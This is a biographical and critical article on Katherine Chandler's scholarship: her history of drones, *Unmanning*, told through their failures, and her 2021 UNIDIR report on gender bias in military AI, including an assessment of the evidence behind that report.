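# Katherine Chandler, media scholar of drones and military AI

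## From rhetoric at Berkeley to a school of foreign service

Katherine Chandler is a scholar of media and technology at Georgetown University in Washington, DC, where she directs the Culture and Politics program of the School of Foreign Service. She is also a Fellow at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous institute in Geneva. According to her UNIDIR profile, she studies drone aircraft, artificial intelligence, data centres and PowerPoint to understand how violence and militarism extend from the human body to global politics. She wrote *Unmanning* (2020), a history of pilotless aircraft, and a 2021 UNIDIR report on gender bias in military AI. In the report, "military AI" includes any application of AI for national security, not only weapons.

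Chandler's degrees are in sociology, photography and rhetoric, and her research examines a habit of speech that matters a good deal to arms control. Armed forces and manufacturers call a drone, an aircraft with no pilot aboard, "unmanned", although pilots, camera operators, analysts and commanders all work to fly it and decide where it fires. Chandler calls the work of making such a weapon appear to act without people "unmanning", and she hears the same habit in talk about AI. In *Kate Chandler on Drone Warfare and Undoing Everyday Militarism*, an episode of the podcast The Good Robot recorded on 24 February 2022, she argued that drones and AI are "only agential to the extent that they are connected to humans". She meant that an explanation of what a system does should start with the people who pay for it, train it, justify it and send it somewhere, though she added that a technology may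 always be out of control too.

### Sociology, photography, rhetoric

In the same interview, Chandler said she earned an undergraduate degree in sociology, then a degree in photography and cultural analysis, and then a PhD in rhetoric from the University of California, Berkeley. She named a university only for the PhD. In her dissertation's acknowledgements, she thanks Mireille Rosello and Margriet Schavemaker as early supporters of her research at the University of Amsterdam. She may have earned the photography degree there, but she mentions no Amsterdam degree and could just as well have been there on a research visit.

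Rhetoric began as the study of persuasion in ancient Greece and Rome. Berkeley's department still requires a course on the classical material, but it also applies the same kind of analysis to modern fields of knowledge. *About the Program*, the department's entry in UC Berkeley's 2014–15 guide, puts the "rhetorical constitution of the arguments" of law, politics, literature, film and philosophy at the centre of its work. This means students ask how a field comes to accept one statement as fact, one document as proof and one speaker as an authority. Doctoral students also take a course on how historians use archives and can choose a seminar on images as a form of argument.

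Someone trained in rhetoric will read the press releases in an aircraft maker's files as closely as the technical reports. In Society and Space's *Review Unmanning by Katherine Chandler*, the reviewer notices roughly this approach in Chandler's book, singling out her use of archives, including scrapbooks and memoirs, to show how language helps make the politics of drones.

Chandler's doctorate carries a "designated emphasis" in New Media, an extra qualification open to students in any Berkeley PhD program. The Berkeley Center for New Media requires three core courses and two electives, a dissertation topic related to new media, and an affiliated scholar on both the examination and dissertation committees, according to UC Berkeley's *About the Program*. In the core methods course, students learn flow charts, scripting languages and circuit diagrams, set up sensing devices in a city, and trace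 how a measurement becomes data, then information, then someone's action, and finally policy. Students could ask to skip a core course, so Chandler may not have taken this one, but the chain from sensor to action closely resembles the one she later studied in drones.

### A film trip to the desert

The project started by accident in 2009, when the artist Paul Chan gave a guest lecture at the Berkeley Art Museum and asked whether anyone wanted to film an intervention about drone warfare outside Las Vegas. Chandler and the artist Claudia Salamanca volunteered. Chandler recalls in her dissertation, *Drone Flight and Failure* (2014), that the trip "changed what I planned to do in graduate school". Drones were not then a major topic of public debate, and few people discussed their growing use for targeted killing.

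Crews at Creech Air Force Base, forty-nine miles from Las Vegas, fly drones around the world from control trailers. According to *System Failures* in The New Inquiry, fourteen peace activists tried to walk onto the base on 9 April 2009, after a week-long vigil, and the sheriff's department arrested them. Some of the activists had protested against American wars for decades. Chan was filming at the same place on the same date, but Chandler does not connect the filming with the vigil.

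Her dissertation committee took the subject seriously before it had much of an audience. Co-chair David Bates is an intellectual historian, and Chandler credits him in the podcast with showing her that Descartes already used the automaton to work out what a human being is. Her other co-chair, Charis Thompson, works in science and technology studies. Samera Esmeir studies legal and political thought, including colonial legal history. Jake Kosek had come to drones through studying bees, a related subject because the US Navy named its first drones after an insect. Fellowships from Berkeley's Townsend Center for the Humanities and from the Center for New Media supported the research and writing.

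Chandler was making art at the same time. The author note to *A Bee with an Electronic Brain*, a journal article on Cold War drones, lists residencies at the Banff Centre and at Provisions Library in 2012 and 2013. Provisions, part of George Mason University in Virginia, brought artists and scholars to Washington for research on art and social change. According to Provisions Library's *Residencies 2012-2014*, each resident had to give public talks and turn the findings into a portfolio. In her statement for Provisions Library, Chandler starts from the word "unmanned" and asks who or what is the "negated being" inside it. According to an early faculty profile, Georgetown University's *Katherine Chandler*, so much of the record was classified, or had been until recently, that in her art she began to build an "unarchive of the unmanned" around what she could not see. Provisions Library's *Art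 as Research* lists an exhibition at George Mason in September and October 2014, where she showed work a few months after completing her doctorate.

### What three fields bring to the study of a weapon

The dissertation covers American pilotless aircraft from 1936 to 1973. Chandler says its method draws on genealogy, science and technology studies, and media studies.

Chandler writes the history of drones as a genealogy, a method practised by Friedrich Nietzsche and later Michel Foucault that looks for breaks, accidents and failures instead of steady progress towards the present. Earlier historians of drones tended to tell a story of progress. Lawrence Newcome, for example, drew the subject as a tree, with radio-controlled aircraft at the base and target drones, cruise missiles and today's unmanned aircraft as the branches. Chandler looks at what the tree leaves out, such as crashes, cancelled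 programmes and words that changed their meaning. The US military uses "drone" strictly for a target plane that gunners shoot at, and Predator pilots wear a patch to insist that they are not drones, because they shoot back. The public still uses the word for the armed aircraft, which a tree of machines can't explain.

Chandler follows two aircraft in depth and acknowledges that this sidelines countless other experiments. Readers can learn from her how those two programmes failed, but not how common such failure was among military aircraft in general.

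Science and technology studies, or STS, is the field that studies how technology and social and political life shape each other. Bruno Latour, one of its founders, held that people and their tools never exist apart. Sheila Jasanoff's term "co-production" adds that how a society knows the world is inseparable from how it chooses to live in it. Chandler cites a concrete example, a study by Timothy Cullen, an Air Force fighter pilot and engineer who observed crews training on the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor. A fast-track Air Force programme had turned the Predator from a reconnaissance aircraft into a weapon in under sixteen months. Cullen found that the ground control unit still reflected the earlier purpose and had not been designed for firing missiles. A procurement decision thus shaped the conditions in which crews later had to make decisions about killing. Chandler objects that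 the people on the ground are largely missing from Cullen's study, at least in its public version.

She takes from media studies an interest in the video link between a drone and its crew. Marshall McLuhan argued that a medium matters more for the change of scale it brings to human affairs than for any message it carries. Lisa Parks, writing on satellite television, described an experience of connection and separation at once. An armed drone's video link gives its crew the same experience, because it lets an operator watch a man for hours while staying on another continent. The link is also selective. The article in The New Inquiry contrasts the crews, who know the aircraft by sight, with the people below, who know it mostly by its noise. A media scholar will want to know what the link transmits, what it leaves out, and what people then feel entitled to do because of the picture.

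### The strike of 4 February 2002

Chandler opens the dissertation with a case in which officials still explained themselves in public. On 4 February 2002, a CIA Predator fired on a small group of men in southeastern Afghanistan, a few months into the American war there. The same day, Congress received a defence budget with more than a billion dollars for unmanned aircraft. Between 6 and 8 February, television news reported that the strike might have killed Osama bin Laden. The aircraft's camera had reportedly shown a tall bearded man, and bad weather and remote terrain delayed any check.

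The *Washington Post* ran a different account on its front page on 10 February. Villagers told the paper that the dead were three local peasants, Ahmad, Daraz and Jahan Gir, who had been gathering scrap metal from the war. Other reporters wrote that the men might have been scrap dealers, or smugglers looking for abandoned weapons. By 11 February soldiers of the 101st Airborne were collecting evidence at the site. Rear Admiral John Stufflebeem of the Joint Chiefs of Staff then told the press, "These were not innocents." Victoria Clarke, the Pentagon's press secretary, called the group "an appropriate target, based on the observation". When journalists asked why villagers would say that three innocent men had died, officials suggested that the villagers wanted the compensation the United States paid for mistaken strikes. There were also reports, never confirmed, that an Al Qaeda finance official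 was among the dead.

Chandler sees a problem in the source of the proof. Operators, and analysts in the United States, had watched the men for hours through the drone's camera. The crew used the same camera to attack them, and officials then relied on its footage to justify the attack. People who identify an enemy from a video feed can't learn from more of the same video that they identified the wrong man. Yet combining surveillance and killing was the reason for arming the Predator. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told Congress that an aircraft able both to gather intelligence and to fire a missile had a "different lethality".

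The reasoning was not entirely circular, however. Stufflebeem justified "not innocents" by citing the soldiers' search of caves and a nearby village and their conversations with local people. Chandler notes that ground forces backed up the pictures, but her argument fits Clarke's "observation" better than Stufflebeem's answer. Still, the ground search is weaker support than it looks. It took place a week after the men were killed, and officials counted what locals told the soldiers as evidence while discounting what villagers told the newspapers.

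The phrase "not innocents" leaves out the men's names, ranks and organisation. It claims much less than "members of Al Qaeda" would, so it is harder to disprove. Chandler, who studied rhetoric, connects this wording to the technology. The definition of an enemy, the evidence for it and the authority to act on it all depended on one system of people and equipment, which its owners called unmanned. In her genealogy, this system joined two older uses of pilotless aircraft, targeting and reconnaissance. Both grew out of practice targets for gunners, which engineers adapted into television-guided weapons in the Second World War and into spy planes in the Cold War, and both were regarded partly as failures.

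Chandler sets this approach apart from legal criticism of drones. *Living Under Drones*, a report from the law schools of New York University and Stanford, documents civilian deaths and assesses the strikes under international law. She thinks such work raises important questions but takes its categories as given, even though the drone is already changing what counts as an enemy, a battlefield or a safe distance. A lawyer could persuasively answer that a fixed standard is most useful when one side controls both the missile and the evidence. Chandler's method cannot establish whether the strike was lawful or who the three men were; for that she depends on the reporters who went and asked. She can explain why the official answers came so easily. By the time she finished the dissertation, officials were not answering questions about CIA drone strikes.

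### Georgetown

Chandler's post is in Culture and Politics, an unusual undergraduate major for a school that trains future diplomats. Georgetown University's *Culture and Politics* describes the major, which is part of the school's foreign service degree, as "dedicated to the critical study of global power". Students take one foundation course, four core courses and five more on a theme they design themselves. According to the university bulletin's entry, also titled *Culture and Politics*, they draw on fields from anthropology and geography to film and the performing arts, and one purpose of the training is the peaceful resolution of conflicts. With that range of fields, Chandler, a rhetorician who also makes art, is less of an outsider there than the school's name would suggest.

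In the podcast, Chandler said that much of the material she studies on American drone warfare comes as PowerPoint slides. As a provocation, she asks students and colleagues what happens if they say of PowerPoint what is easily said of drone video, that it makes killing at a distance easier. Slides also put distance between the people who decide and the people they decide about, and anyone who has worked in an office has used them. A second project, "Drone Publics", is part of recent work that also covers commercial, humanitarian and medical drones. It has a pilot grant from Georgetown University, according to the university's *Kate Chandler*.

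Georgetown's profiles don't give the year she was appointed. The first dated UNIDIR record, the author note to *Does Military AI Have Gender?* (December 2021), lists her as an assistant professor affiliated both with Culture and Politics and with Science, Technology and International Affairs. She was still an assistant professor on 14 March 2022, when she published a research summary of the report. Georgetown and UNIDIR now both list her as an associate professor, and UNIDIR also lists her as director of Culture and Politics. Neither dates the promotion or the start of the directorship.

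## A history of drones told through their failures

*Unmanning* (Rutgers University Press, March 2020) follows pilotless aircraft from 1936 to 1992. Chandler argues that drones have always depended on people, and that calling them "unmanned" hides the politics of their use. In *Book review* (2021), published in *Security Dialogue*, Katharine Hall explains that Chandler treats the drone as a mixture of people, machines and media that observers often confuse. Hall adds that Chandler finds the politics at moments of breakdown. A crash reveals the people involved, who can go unnoticed while the aircraft works, because someone has to run out onto the runway.

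The book grew out of her dissertation and her articles on wartime television drones, the Cold War Firebee and the idea of the cyborg.

### Target planes and the guns that missed them

Admiral William Standley, the US Navy's chief of naval operations, watched British gunners practise shooting at a radio-controlled plane, the Queen Bee, during a naval conference in London that opened in December 1935. In March 1936 he wrote that the US fleet had an "urgent need" for one. American gunners trained on a sleeve that a piloted aircraft towed along a steady course, which prepared them poorly for a bomber that turned or dived.

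Delmar Fahrney, a naval officer, led the project. His engineers sent each command as a tone on a radio signal. Filters in the drone separated the tones, and each tone moved part of the controls. A pilot on the ground handled take-off and landing. For the rest of the flight, a second pilot flew the drone from a control plane about a mile away and had to keep it in sight. In early tests, a safety pilot rode in the drone.

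On the first test flight the drone lurched about, which Fahrney blamed on "a drunken pilot". Someone had crossed the wires for left and right. Chandler notes that the team took several minutes to work this out, partly because the safety pilot, Fred Wallace, kept switching off the radio gear and levelling the plane. In November 1937 they flew the drone with nobody aboard and called the flight "nolo", a pun on "solo" that later stood for "no live operator". Fahrney and Wallace were both operating the drone by radio during the flight. The nose dropped on landing and the front wheel broke off.

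The Navy first flew the drone against a warship, the USS *Ranger*, on 24 August 1938. The *Ranger*'s gunners had hit towed sleeves seven times, but they missed the drone on both passes. Its own controllers then lost it, and it spun into the sea. A few weeks later the USS *Utah* shot down a diving drone, and its commander concluded that the Navy's defences were sound. In March 1939 the *Utah* fired 1,500 live rounds at diving drones without a hit. In ninety-nine trials between 1938 and 1940, gunfire hit seventeen drones, while mechanical failure, weather and unknown causes destroyed nineteen.

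A successful drone flight thus meant that the Navy's gunners had failed to shoot the drone down, so what counted as failure depended on whether one was judging the drone or the gunners. A review board warned in 1940 that the fleet's guns could not stop a determined modern air attack. Chandler connects this with Pearl Harbor, where naval gunners brought down 29 of 353 Japanese aircraft. The comparison is a little loose, because a surprise attack tests readiness as much as aim. A closer comparison is a March 1941 drill in which the Navy told a ship that a drone would attack within a given two-hour period. In such practices, drones often passed overhead without anyone firing.

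The Army's target planes had an even less orderly beginning. Reginald Denny, a Hollywood actor who ran a model aircraft company, chatted to a studio publicity man about a possible radio-controlled model. Newspapers reported that he was about to produce one, and an Army colonel contacted him. Both flights at the 1938 Army trial ended in crashes within five minutes, yet by 1945 Denny's company had built more than 10,000 targets. Denny called his part in it "in a sense accidental", which fits Chandler's argument against a history of planned progress. But the accident mattered only because the Army already wanted such a target, though not urgently.

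### American Kamikazes

From his first months in charge, Fahrney had wanted a weapon as well as a target. Vladimir Zworykin, a television engineer at the Radio Corporation of America, had proposed one in 1934. It was a flying torpedo with a camera in its nose, which an operator miles away would steer by watching a screen. Zworykin offered it as a technical substitute for Japanese suicide pilots. Eight days after Pearl Harbor, Captain Oscar Smith asked for much the same thing, "a suicide pilot who will not falter". Chandler points out how odd it was that American officers described the enemy's tactics as inhuman and then promoted their own machine as a way to copy them.

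The Navy's assault drone, the TDR, carried a 2,000-pound bomb. In a demonstration near Guadalcanal in July 1944, two of four drones hit a beached freighter while the control planes stayed seven miles away. The Navy's film of the test first shows a drone alone on a runway. Then another drone tips onto its nose, and the ground crew appear in the shot.

Between 27 September and 26 October 1944, a Navy unit launched forty-six of these drones against Japanese positions in the South Pacific. Twenty-nine detonated, and the rest were lost to anti-aircraft fire, weather or faults. The commanders counted nearly half as hits and were pleased. But in most attacks on targets other than a lighthouse and a grounded ship, the operators could barely see the target on the screen or couldn't see it at all.

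The 15 October mission shows what a technical explanation can leave out. The official record lists television failure as the cause of the crash and "the south end of Hospital Ridge" as its location. James Hall, who was at the television controls, wrote decades later in his memoir, *American Kamikaze*, that the drone had veered and struck a red cross on a white hospital roof. He remembered the cross growing on the screen until the picture went blank. Hall also blamed a malfunction, and a late memoir is weaker evidence than a record made at the time. But because the record mentions no building, its readers would have no reason to ask who was inside.

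Chandler also concludes from the operators' accounts that television drew them into the attack while keeping them out of danger. Billy Joe Thomas, a control pilot, recalled that he "got shot down once or twice", meaning that his drone was shot down. He added that in a piloted plane it would have meant a funeral.

In Europe, the Army and Navy packed worn-out B-17 bombers with explosives. A pilot took off and parachuted out, leaving a crew in another plane to steer the bomber by radio and television. Two Navy men, Joseph Kennedy and Wilford Willy, died when their load exploded before they could jump. On 3 September 1944, an operator aiming at submarine pens on Helgoland mistook a neighbouring island for the target and flew the bomber into it. One of the twelve television-guided missions hit its target. In one report, the Army judged the results unsatisfactory but considered the value of the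 equipment proved.

The Navy had decided to end its programme before the Pacific missions began. Fahrney blamed rivalry inside the service, above all the reluctance of Admiral John Towers, one of its first pilots, to see a robot replace an aviator. Chandler uses the dispute to argue that institutions help decide which machines count as failures. That seems right but incomplete. Fahrney had his own career to defend, and early drone models were slow and well over budget, so a commander with working bombers had practical reasons to prefer them.

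### The Firebee and the missing prisoner

Ryan Aeronautical, a San Diego company, won a contract in 1948 for a jet-powered target called the Firebee, which had no cockpit. The company announced it in 1953 as a "bee with an electronic brain". Chandler's essay in the journal *Humanity*, *A Bee with an Electronic Brain*, takes its title from that phrase. Chandler notes that the public took little interest in these drones compared with other aerospace projects of the time.

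According to the company's engineers, the Firebee's "brain" responded to only five radio commands: climb, dive, turn, fly level, and change engine speed. Operators kept stalling the aircraft because it soon flew out of sight, so the engineers preset the engine power for particular rates of climb and descent. The publicity described the operators only as "ghostlike controls" somewhere over the horizon.

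The word "unmanned" acquired a diplomatic use in 1960. On 21 April Robert Schwanhausser, Ryan's project manager, told the Air Force that sending piloted U-2 spy planes over unfriendly countries was an unnecessary risk and offered a modified Firebee instead. Ten days later Soviet forces shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. A 1961 Air Force position paper listed as the first advantage of pilotless aircraft that presidential approval would be easier to get with no "possible prisoner". This is the best evidence in the dissertation for Chandler's thesis, because the planners themselves wrote down the political reason for removing the pilot from spying missions that people would still order.

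In February 1962 the Air Force ordered four reconnaissance Firebees, for delivery in ninety days. Each followed a preset course, using a gyrocompass and a timer made from a telephone switch, while crews tracked it from a launch plane and the ground. On the third long flight the tracking link dropped for a moment, the emergency parachute opened, and the drone came down between two mountain peaks in New Mexico. The helicopter sent to collect it crashed. Armed Ryan employees took the secret aircraft apart and carried it out. Within days they flew it over the same mountains to photograph the wrecked helicopter.

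Another drone came down inside the fence of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory in August 1969, after drifting over the main plutonium plant and dripping fuel. Reporters climbed trees for a better view, and the Air Force had to admit that its reconnaissance drone existed.

By then Firebees were photographing Southeast Asia and collecting electronic signals there, eventually on more than 3,000 flights. Chandler treats their crashes and navigational errors as gaps in a view from above that officials presented as complete. The number of flights complicates a history of failure, though, because an air force does not send out the same type of aircraft thousands of times unless it benefits. Chandler's idea of failure includes crashes, wrong pictures and eventual cancellation, and a programme can suffer all of them and still be useful to the people running it.

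Ryan's own staff joked about these failures in a comic film, *Nobody's Perfect* (1972). It includes footage of a Firebee that pitched up after its release in January 1966 and hit an engine of the plane that had launched it. The film shows two pairs of hands fighting over a control knob. The engineer on board at the time blamed a circuit, and everyone survived.

### Bikini, the Bekaa Valley and a bribery scandal

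One chapter of the book covers the drones that the United States used in nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Americans could keep pilots away from the explosions, but the islanders lost their home and suffered lasting harm to their health. These drones are Chandler's clearest example of aircraft that were "unmanned" only from their owners' point of view. In a passage that Hall quotes, she argues that American claims to machine-like global control depended on "erasing the land below".

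The last case starts with the reconnaissance Firebees that Ryan sold to Israel in 1971 and that Israeli forces used in the 1973 war. In the 1980s Israel flew surveillance drones over the Bekaa Valley in Lebanon. The American military took their success as a lesson and acquired its own drone, the Pioneer, amid a bribery scandal. Hall thinks this is one of the most interesting chapters, because histories of the drone strike often leave the episode out. Chandler uses "corruption" to mean both the bribes and live images that are corrupted as a computer file can be. The pun is clever, but the argument relies heavily on it. A bribe is evidence about how officials bought an aircraft, but it doesn't show that the aircraft's pictures were wrong. To show that, Chandler needs the separate point that live video is prone to error and hard to interpret.

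### The drone as cyborg

The most theoretical of the articles, *A Drone Manifesto*, published in the feminist journal *Catalyst*, also starts from the Firebee's "brain". Chandler traces the company's language to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. A founding paper of 1943 described both by their inputs and their outputs in response to their surroundings. Engineers call a device a "black box" when they describe it this way without looking inside. Ryan's publicists described a physical black box, with a control stick and switches, that sent commands to the drone. Their wording makes the box appear to give the orders and leaves out the person holding the stick.

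Chandler draws on Donna Haraway's "A Cyborg Manifesto" (1985), which used the cyborg, a fusion of organism and machine, to question the divisions between human and machine and between men and women. Haraway hoped such mixtures might weaken old hierarchies, but recognised that they came from the military and its industries. Chandler argues that a drone is a cyborg whose owners never admit that it is part human. Calling it "unmanned" denies the human part and also brings in gender.

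More surprisingly, Chandler also uses the article to criticize opponents of drone warfare. In George Brant's play *Grounded* (2013), a fighter pilot moves to drones and breaks down when she mistakes a child on her screen for her own daughter. Chandler asks why bombing "minarets and concrete" from a cockpit had never troubled the pilot. In 2014 the peace group CODEPINK acted out a drone strike on a white American couple's wedding outside the White House, in response to a strike on a wedding procession in Yemen that had killed twelve civilians. Chandler supports the effort to hold the United States responsible but objects that the performance removed the Yemenis from their own story. She wants people to ask about the civil war, the regional powers and the Yemeni government's reported help with intelligence.

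This is clearly a better guide to what happened in Yemen, but it might be a weaker protest, because a passer-by can understand a wedding in a few seconds. Naming everyone connected with a strike also risks letting each of them blame the others. Chandler sees part of this problem and insists that Yemeni cooperation does not absolve the United States. She ends by accepting responsibility for the joint system, with the phrase "I am not not a drone", but she doesn't work out how to divide that responsibility among its members.

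### Evolution or a series of breaks

Remote attack became practical when it did because communications and computing improved. The histories of progress that Chandler writes against, such as Newcome's *Unmanned Aviation* (2004) and the work of Thomas Ehrhard, a historian of Air Force drones, explain this better than her account does. An operator who mistook one island for another in 1944 had a blurred picture, which then cut out. Chandler herself says that digital computing, new materials and satellite links make today's drones significantly different from the early ones.

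Her approach is better at explaining why people abandoned some machines and later claimed them as predecessors. Fahrney finished a 1,600-page history in 1957, when ballistic missiles were in favour, and the Navy would not publish it. In the early 1980s he presented his assault drones as the first guided missiles and as forerunners of the cruise missile. The Navy now describes them as the first unmanned combat aircraft. Each generation judged the same machines by the weapons of its own time. The engineers' accounts are still the better starting point for learning how the guidance worked.

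### What the reviewers made of it

Hall values the archival research and the new stories it uncovers, and wants to extend the idea of "unmanning" further than Chandler does. Police body cameras, for instance, also produce footage that can hide the choices of the people behind it. The comparison is promising, but an officer wearing a camera is in plain view, so "unmanning" would have to mean something broader than making a person disappear.

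Antipode Online's *Book Review Symposium* followed in March 2022. In the introduction, Shiloh Krupar, a Georgetown colleague whom Chandler thanks in the dissertation, praises the book for showing how people repeatedly put the failed project back together and called it progress. Alison Williams writes about disruption and the unplanned aftermaths of drone projects. Craig Jones develops the themes of corruption and secrecy. Geoff Boyce places drones within American counterinsurgency and the legal arrangements that protect those who carry it out. Boyce's subject fills a gap, because even when a crash reveals who was operating a drone, only law and politics determine whether anyone is held accountable. In reply, Chandler explains the book's method and describes its development from a 2002 protest to the 2020 pandemic.

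An Antipode Online reviewer, quoted by UBC Press, notes that failed experiments in drone warfare today "maim, kill, and destroy" more than they crash. This matters for a history told through failures, because a drone that falls into the sea has obviously failed, but a missile that works perfectly and kills the wrong person may be recorded as a success.

### Can the history reach machine learning?

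An endorsement on the Rutgers University Press site calls the book's history urgent because more secretive and autonomous technologies are replacing the familiar drones. One could equally conclude that the history is out of date, since it ends in 1992 and in most of its cases somebody held a control stick or watched a screen. A weapon that has learned from examples to recognise its targets might fire without a remote operator, and "unmanned" would then describe it more accurately than it described Fahrney's "nolo" flight.

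The reconnaissance Firebee is the closest precedent for learning systems. Nobody had to steer it along its route because engineers had already set the headings and times. Similarly, people choose the examples a learning system learns from, decide how certain it must be before it acts, and pick where to release it. Chandler's history gives good reason to look for human decisions well before the moment of firing.

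It is less help in explaining mistakes. Fahrney's team traced the drunken flight to crossed wires, and Ryan's engineers traced the 1966 collision to a circuit, but when a system that has learned from thousands of examples fails, there may be no single part to blame. The first test flight does suggest a risk in supervising automatic weapons. Each time Wallace levelled the plane, he made it harder for his colleagues to see that the controls were crossed, and a supervisor who quietly corrects a weapon's errors could hide a fault in the same way.

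## The 2021 United Nations report on gender and military AI

Chandler's history of drones drew attention to the people behind machines that their owners called unmanned. When she turned to military AI, she was writing for diplomats who had already accepted, in 2019, that the way humans and machines work together is crucial to keeping autonomous weapons within the laws of war. Once activated, these weapons select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. Chandler objected that the diplomats' discussions treated the "human" as having no gender, race or age.

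### The institute and the expert group

UNIDIR researches disarmament and brings governments together to discuss it. It belongs to the United Nations but depends on voluntary funding, and its authors alone are responsible for their conclusions. Its reports therefore have no legal force and don't state UN policy. Canada, Ireland, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom supported the gender programme that published Chandler's report.

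The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Government delegations negotiate, and campaigners and research institutes can attend and comment. The group adopts its reports by consensus, so a single delegation can keep a phrase out. In 2019, the convention's member states endorsed the group's guiding principles, which require autonomous weapons to fit within a responsible chain of human command and control.

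In September 2021 the group was negotiating a draft paper that named "social biases, including gender and racial bias" as a key consideration. Some states and civil society organisations welcomed the phrase, according to The Global Observatory's *AI is Often Biased*. Others opposed it, partly because they wanted more research into whether AI systems are biased. Chandler wrote the article while working as a UNIDIR consultant on the unfinished report. She acknowledged that little research existed on military systems, but argued that diplomats could extrapolate from civilian ones and shouldn't use the lack of research to justify ignoring the problem.

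Chandler presented the findings of *Does Military AI Have Gender?* at an online event on 7 December 2021. The panel included Jane Pinelis, chief of test and evaluation at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, who worked on the kind of testing that Chandler wanted to change. Some citations date the report to July 2021, but this must be wrong because the report cites a document dated 27 September.

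### How bias gets into a model

The report focuses on machine learning, in which a computer finds statistical patterns in examples instead of following rules a programmer has written. Chandler argues that bias can enter at every stage of a system's life, starting with the collection of examples. Developers take much of this data from the internet, which about 40 per cent of the world's population, mostly women and girls, could not use in 2021.

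ImageNet, a database that helped advance computer vision, shows what can go wrong when data is collected and labelled. Its makers gathered more than 14 million images from the internet and paid pieceworkers to sort them into over 20,000 categories. More than half the images came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and less than 3 per cent from China and India. The categories for people included "alcoholic" and "hooker". After a 2019 review, the makers removed more than 600,000 images of people. Tools trained on ImageNet labelled a white woman in a white wedding dress as a bride, but a North Indian woman in a wedding sari as performance art.

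A model can strengthen the patterns in its training data as well as copy them. One model trained on Google News articles strengthened their association between "computer scientist" and "man". Tests often miss such problems because they resemble the training too closely. Researchers built ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects lying on their sides, seen from odd angles or surrounded by clutter. Image-recognition accuracy fell from 97 per cent on the ImageNet collection to between 50 and 55 per cent on ObjectNet. ObjectNet tests how well models handle unfamiliar pictures rather than gender bias, but a model may have the same trouble with people whose clothes or surroundings rarely appear in its training data.

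Once a system is in use, its operators may trust it too much. American police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking after a false facial recognition match, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes the case and reports at least nine such wrongful arrests documented in the United States by March 2026. Risks remain after a system is discarded, because its data may survive. Chandler is particularly concerned that armed forces could weaponize data about refugees or data from post-conflict relief.

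### Accurate, and still biased

Chandler uses "gender bias" to mean the ways a society or system privileges one gender over others. This differs from the statistical sense, in which a sample is biased when it differs systematically from the population. By her definition, even a model that perfectly describes an unequal society will have gender bias. For example, a recruiting program trained on an army's past recruits may correctly learn that most were men, and then pass over qualified women.

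She also cites a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. A 2016 study found that it put Black people in the high-risk category twice as often and overstated the risk for women. The company replied that its method was statistically accurate and that the differences reflected society. The result for women doesn't illustrate Chandler's point as well as the recruiting example does, because a program that overstates women's risk is inaccurate about women.

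The same reasoning applies to the word "human". When developers say that a system recognises humans, they mean the humans in their data. Chandler draws on the writer Caroline Criado Perez to argue that men are usually the default. In 2020 Nand Mulchandani, chief technology officer of the Pentagon's AI centre, admitted that the data for current systems did not represent the world's terrain or faces.

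Chandler faced the problem again when choosing the report's cover. UNIDIR's designers first offered a blue cyborg with feminine lips, and she objected that the image was stereotyped and showed nothing lethal. The next pictures showed white, heavily masculine soldiers. She wanted a mixed team of men and women working with a digital system, but there was too little time and no suitable stock image. She chose a male soldier and hoped that readers would see him as answering "yes" to the question in the title.

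### What the evidence showed, and what newer tests show

The broadest figure in the report comes from a review of 133 biased AI systems that organisations used in different economic sectors between 1988 and 2021. The reviewers found gender bias in 59 of them, or 44 per cent, and both gender and racial bias in 34. Chandler correctly presents this as a review of biased systems. The figures don't measure how common bias is in AI as a whole, because the reviewers counted only systems already known to be biased, but they are good evidence that bias has occurred repeatedly and in many industries. That was enough to answer the delegates who doubted that it existed.

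The facial audit is stronger because Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran the tests themselves. They tested three commercial programs and found error rates below 1 per cent for lighter-skinned men and up to 35 per cent for darker-skinned women. Chandler calls the programs "facial-recognition algorithms", but they classified faces as male or female rather than identifying people. The companies substantially reduced the gaps after the audit, according to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). Chandler notes that a later evaluation found lower error rates, though they were still lower for men than for women.

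Newer research on face recognition has less uniform findings. NIST (2019), the US standards institute, found that when algorithms searched a large database for a face, the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, tested general AI models that can compare two photographs. On one of their two data sets, white people had the highest error rate in five of the eight usable models, which differs from the pattern researchers often find in older systems.

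The weakest figure in the report is Chandler's claim that a speech-recognition program was 70 per cent more likely to recognise men's speech accurately than women's. She cites *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions* (2017) by the linguist Rachael Tatman, which doesn't contain that figure. Tatman checked YouTube's captions for 80 people reading isolated words that English speakers pronounce in different ways. She found more errors for women, but noted that some earlier studies had found the opposite.

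The 70 per cent figure comes from a smaller check that Tatman had made of 50 videos in 2016. Larson's *Research shows gender bias in Google's voice recognition* quotes her explanation that if you picked a man and a woman at random from her sample, there was an almost 70 per cent chance that the man would have the more accurate captions. This measures how often men had more accurate captions, but not how large the difference was. According to the Eticas Foundation, YouTube captioned 60 per cent of the average man's words correctly and 47 per cent of the average woman's, so a man's words were about 28 per cent more likely to be captioned correctly.

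Other studies gave little support to even the smaller gap. In a follow-up the same year, Tatman and Kasten (2017), in *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech*, found no reliable difference between men and women in either Bing's or YouTube's transcripts, though YouTube's accuracy did vary by race and dialect. Chandler could have known this in 2021. Dubois, Holliday and colleagues (2024), in *Fair or Fare?*, ran talks by 846 TED speakers through seven platforms and found that the transcripts were less accurate for men and for non-native speakers. *AHELM* (2025), an evaluation of audio models, found no significant difference between the sexes in most of its tests.

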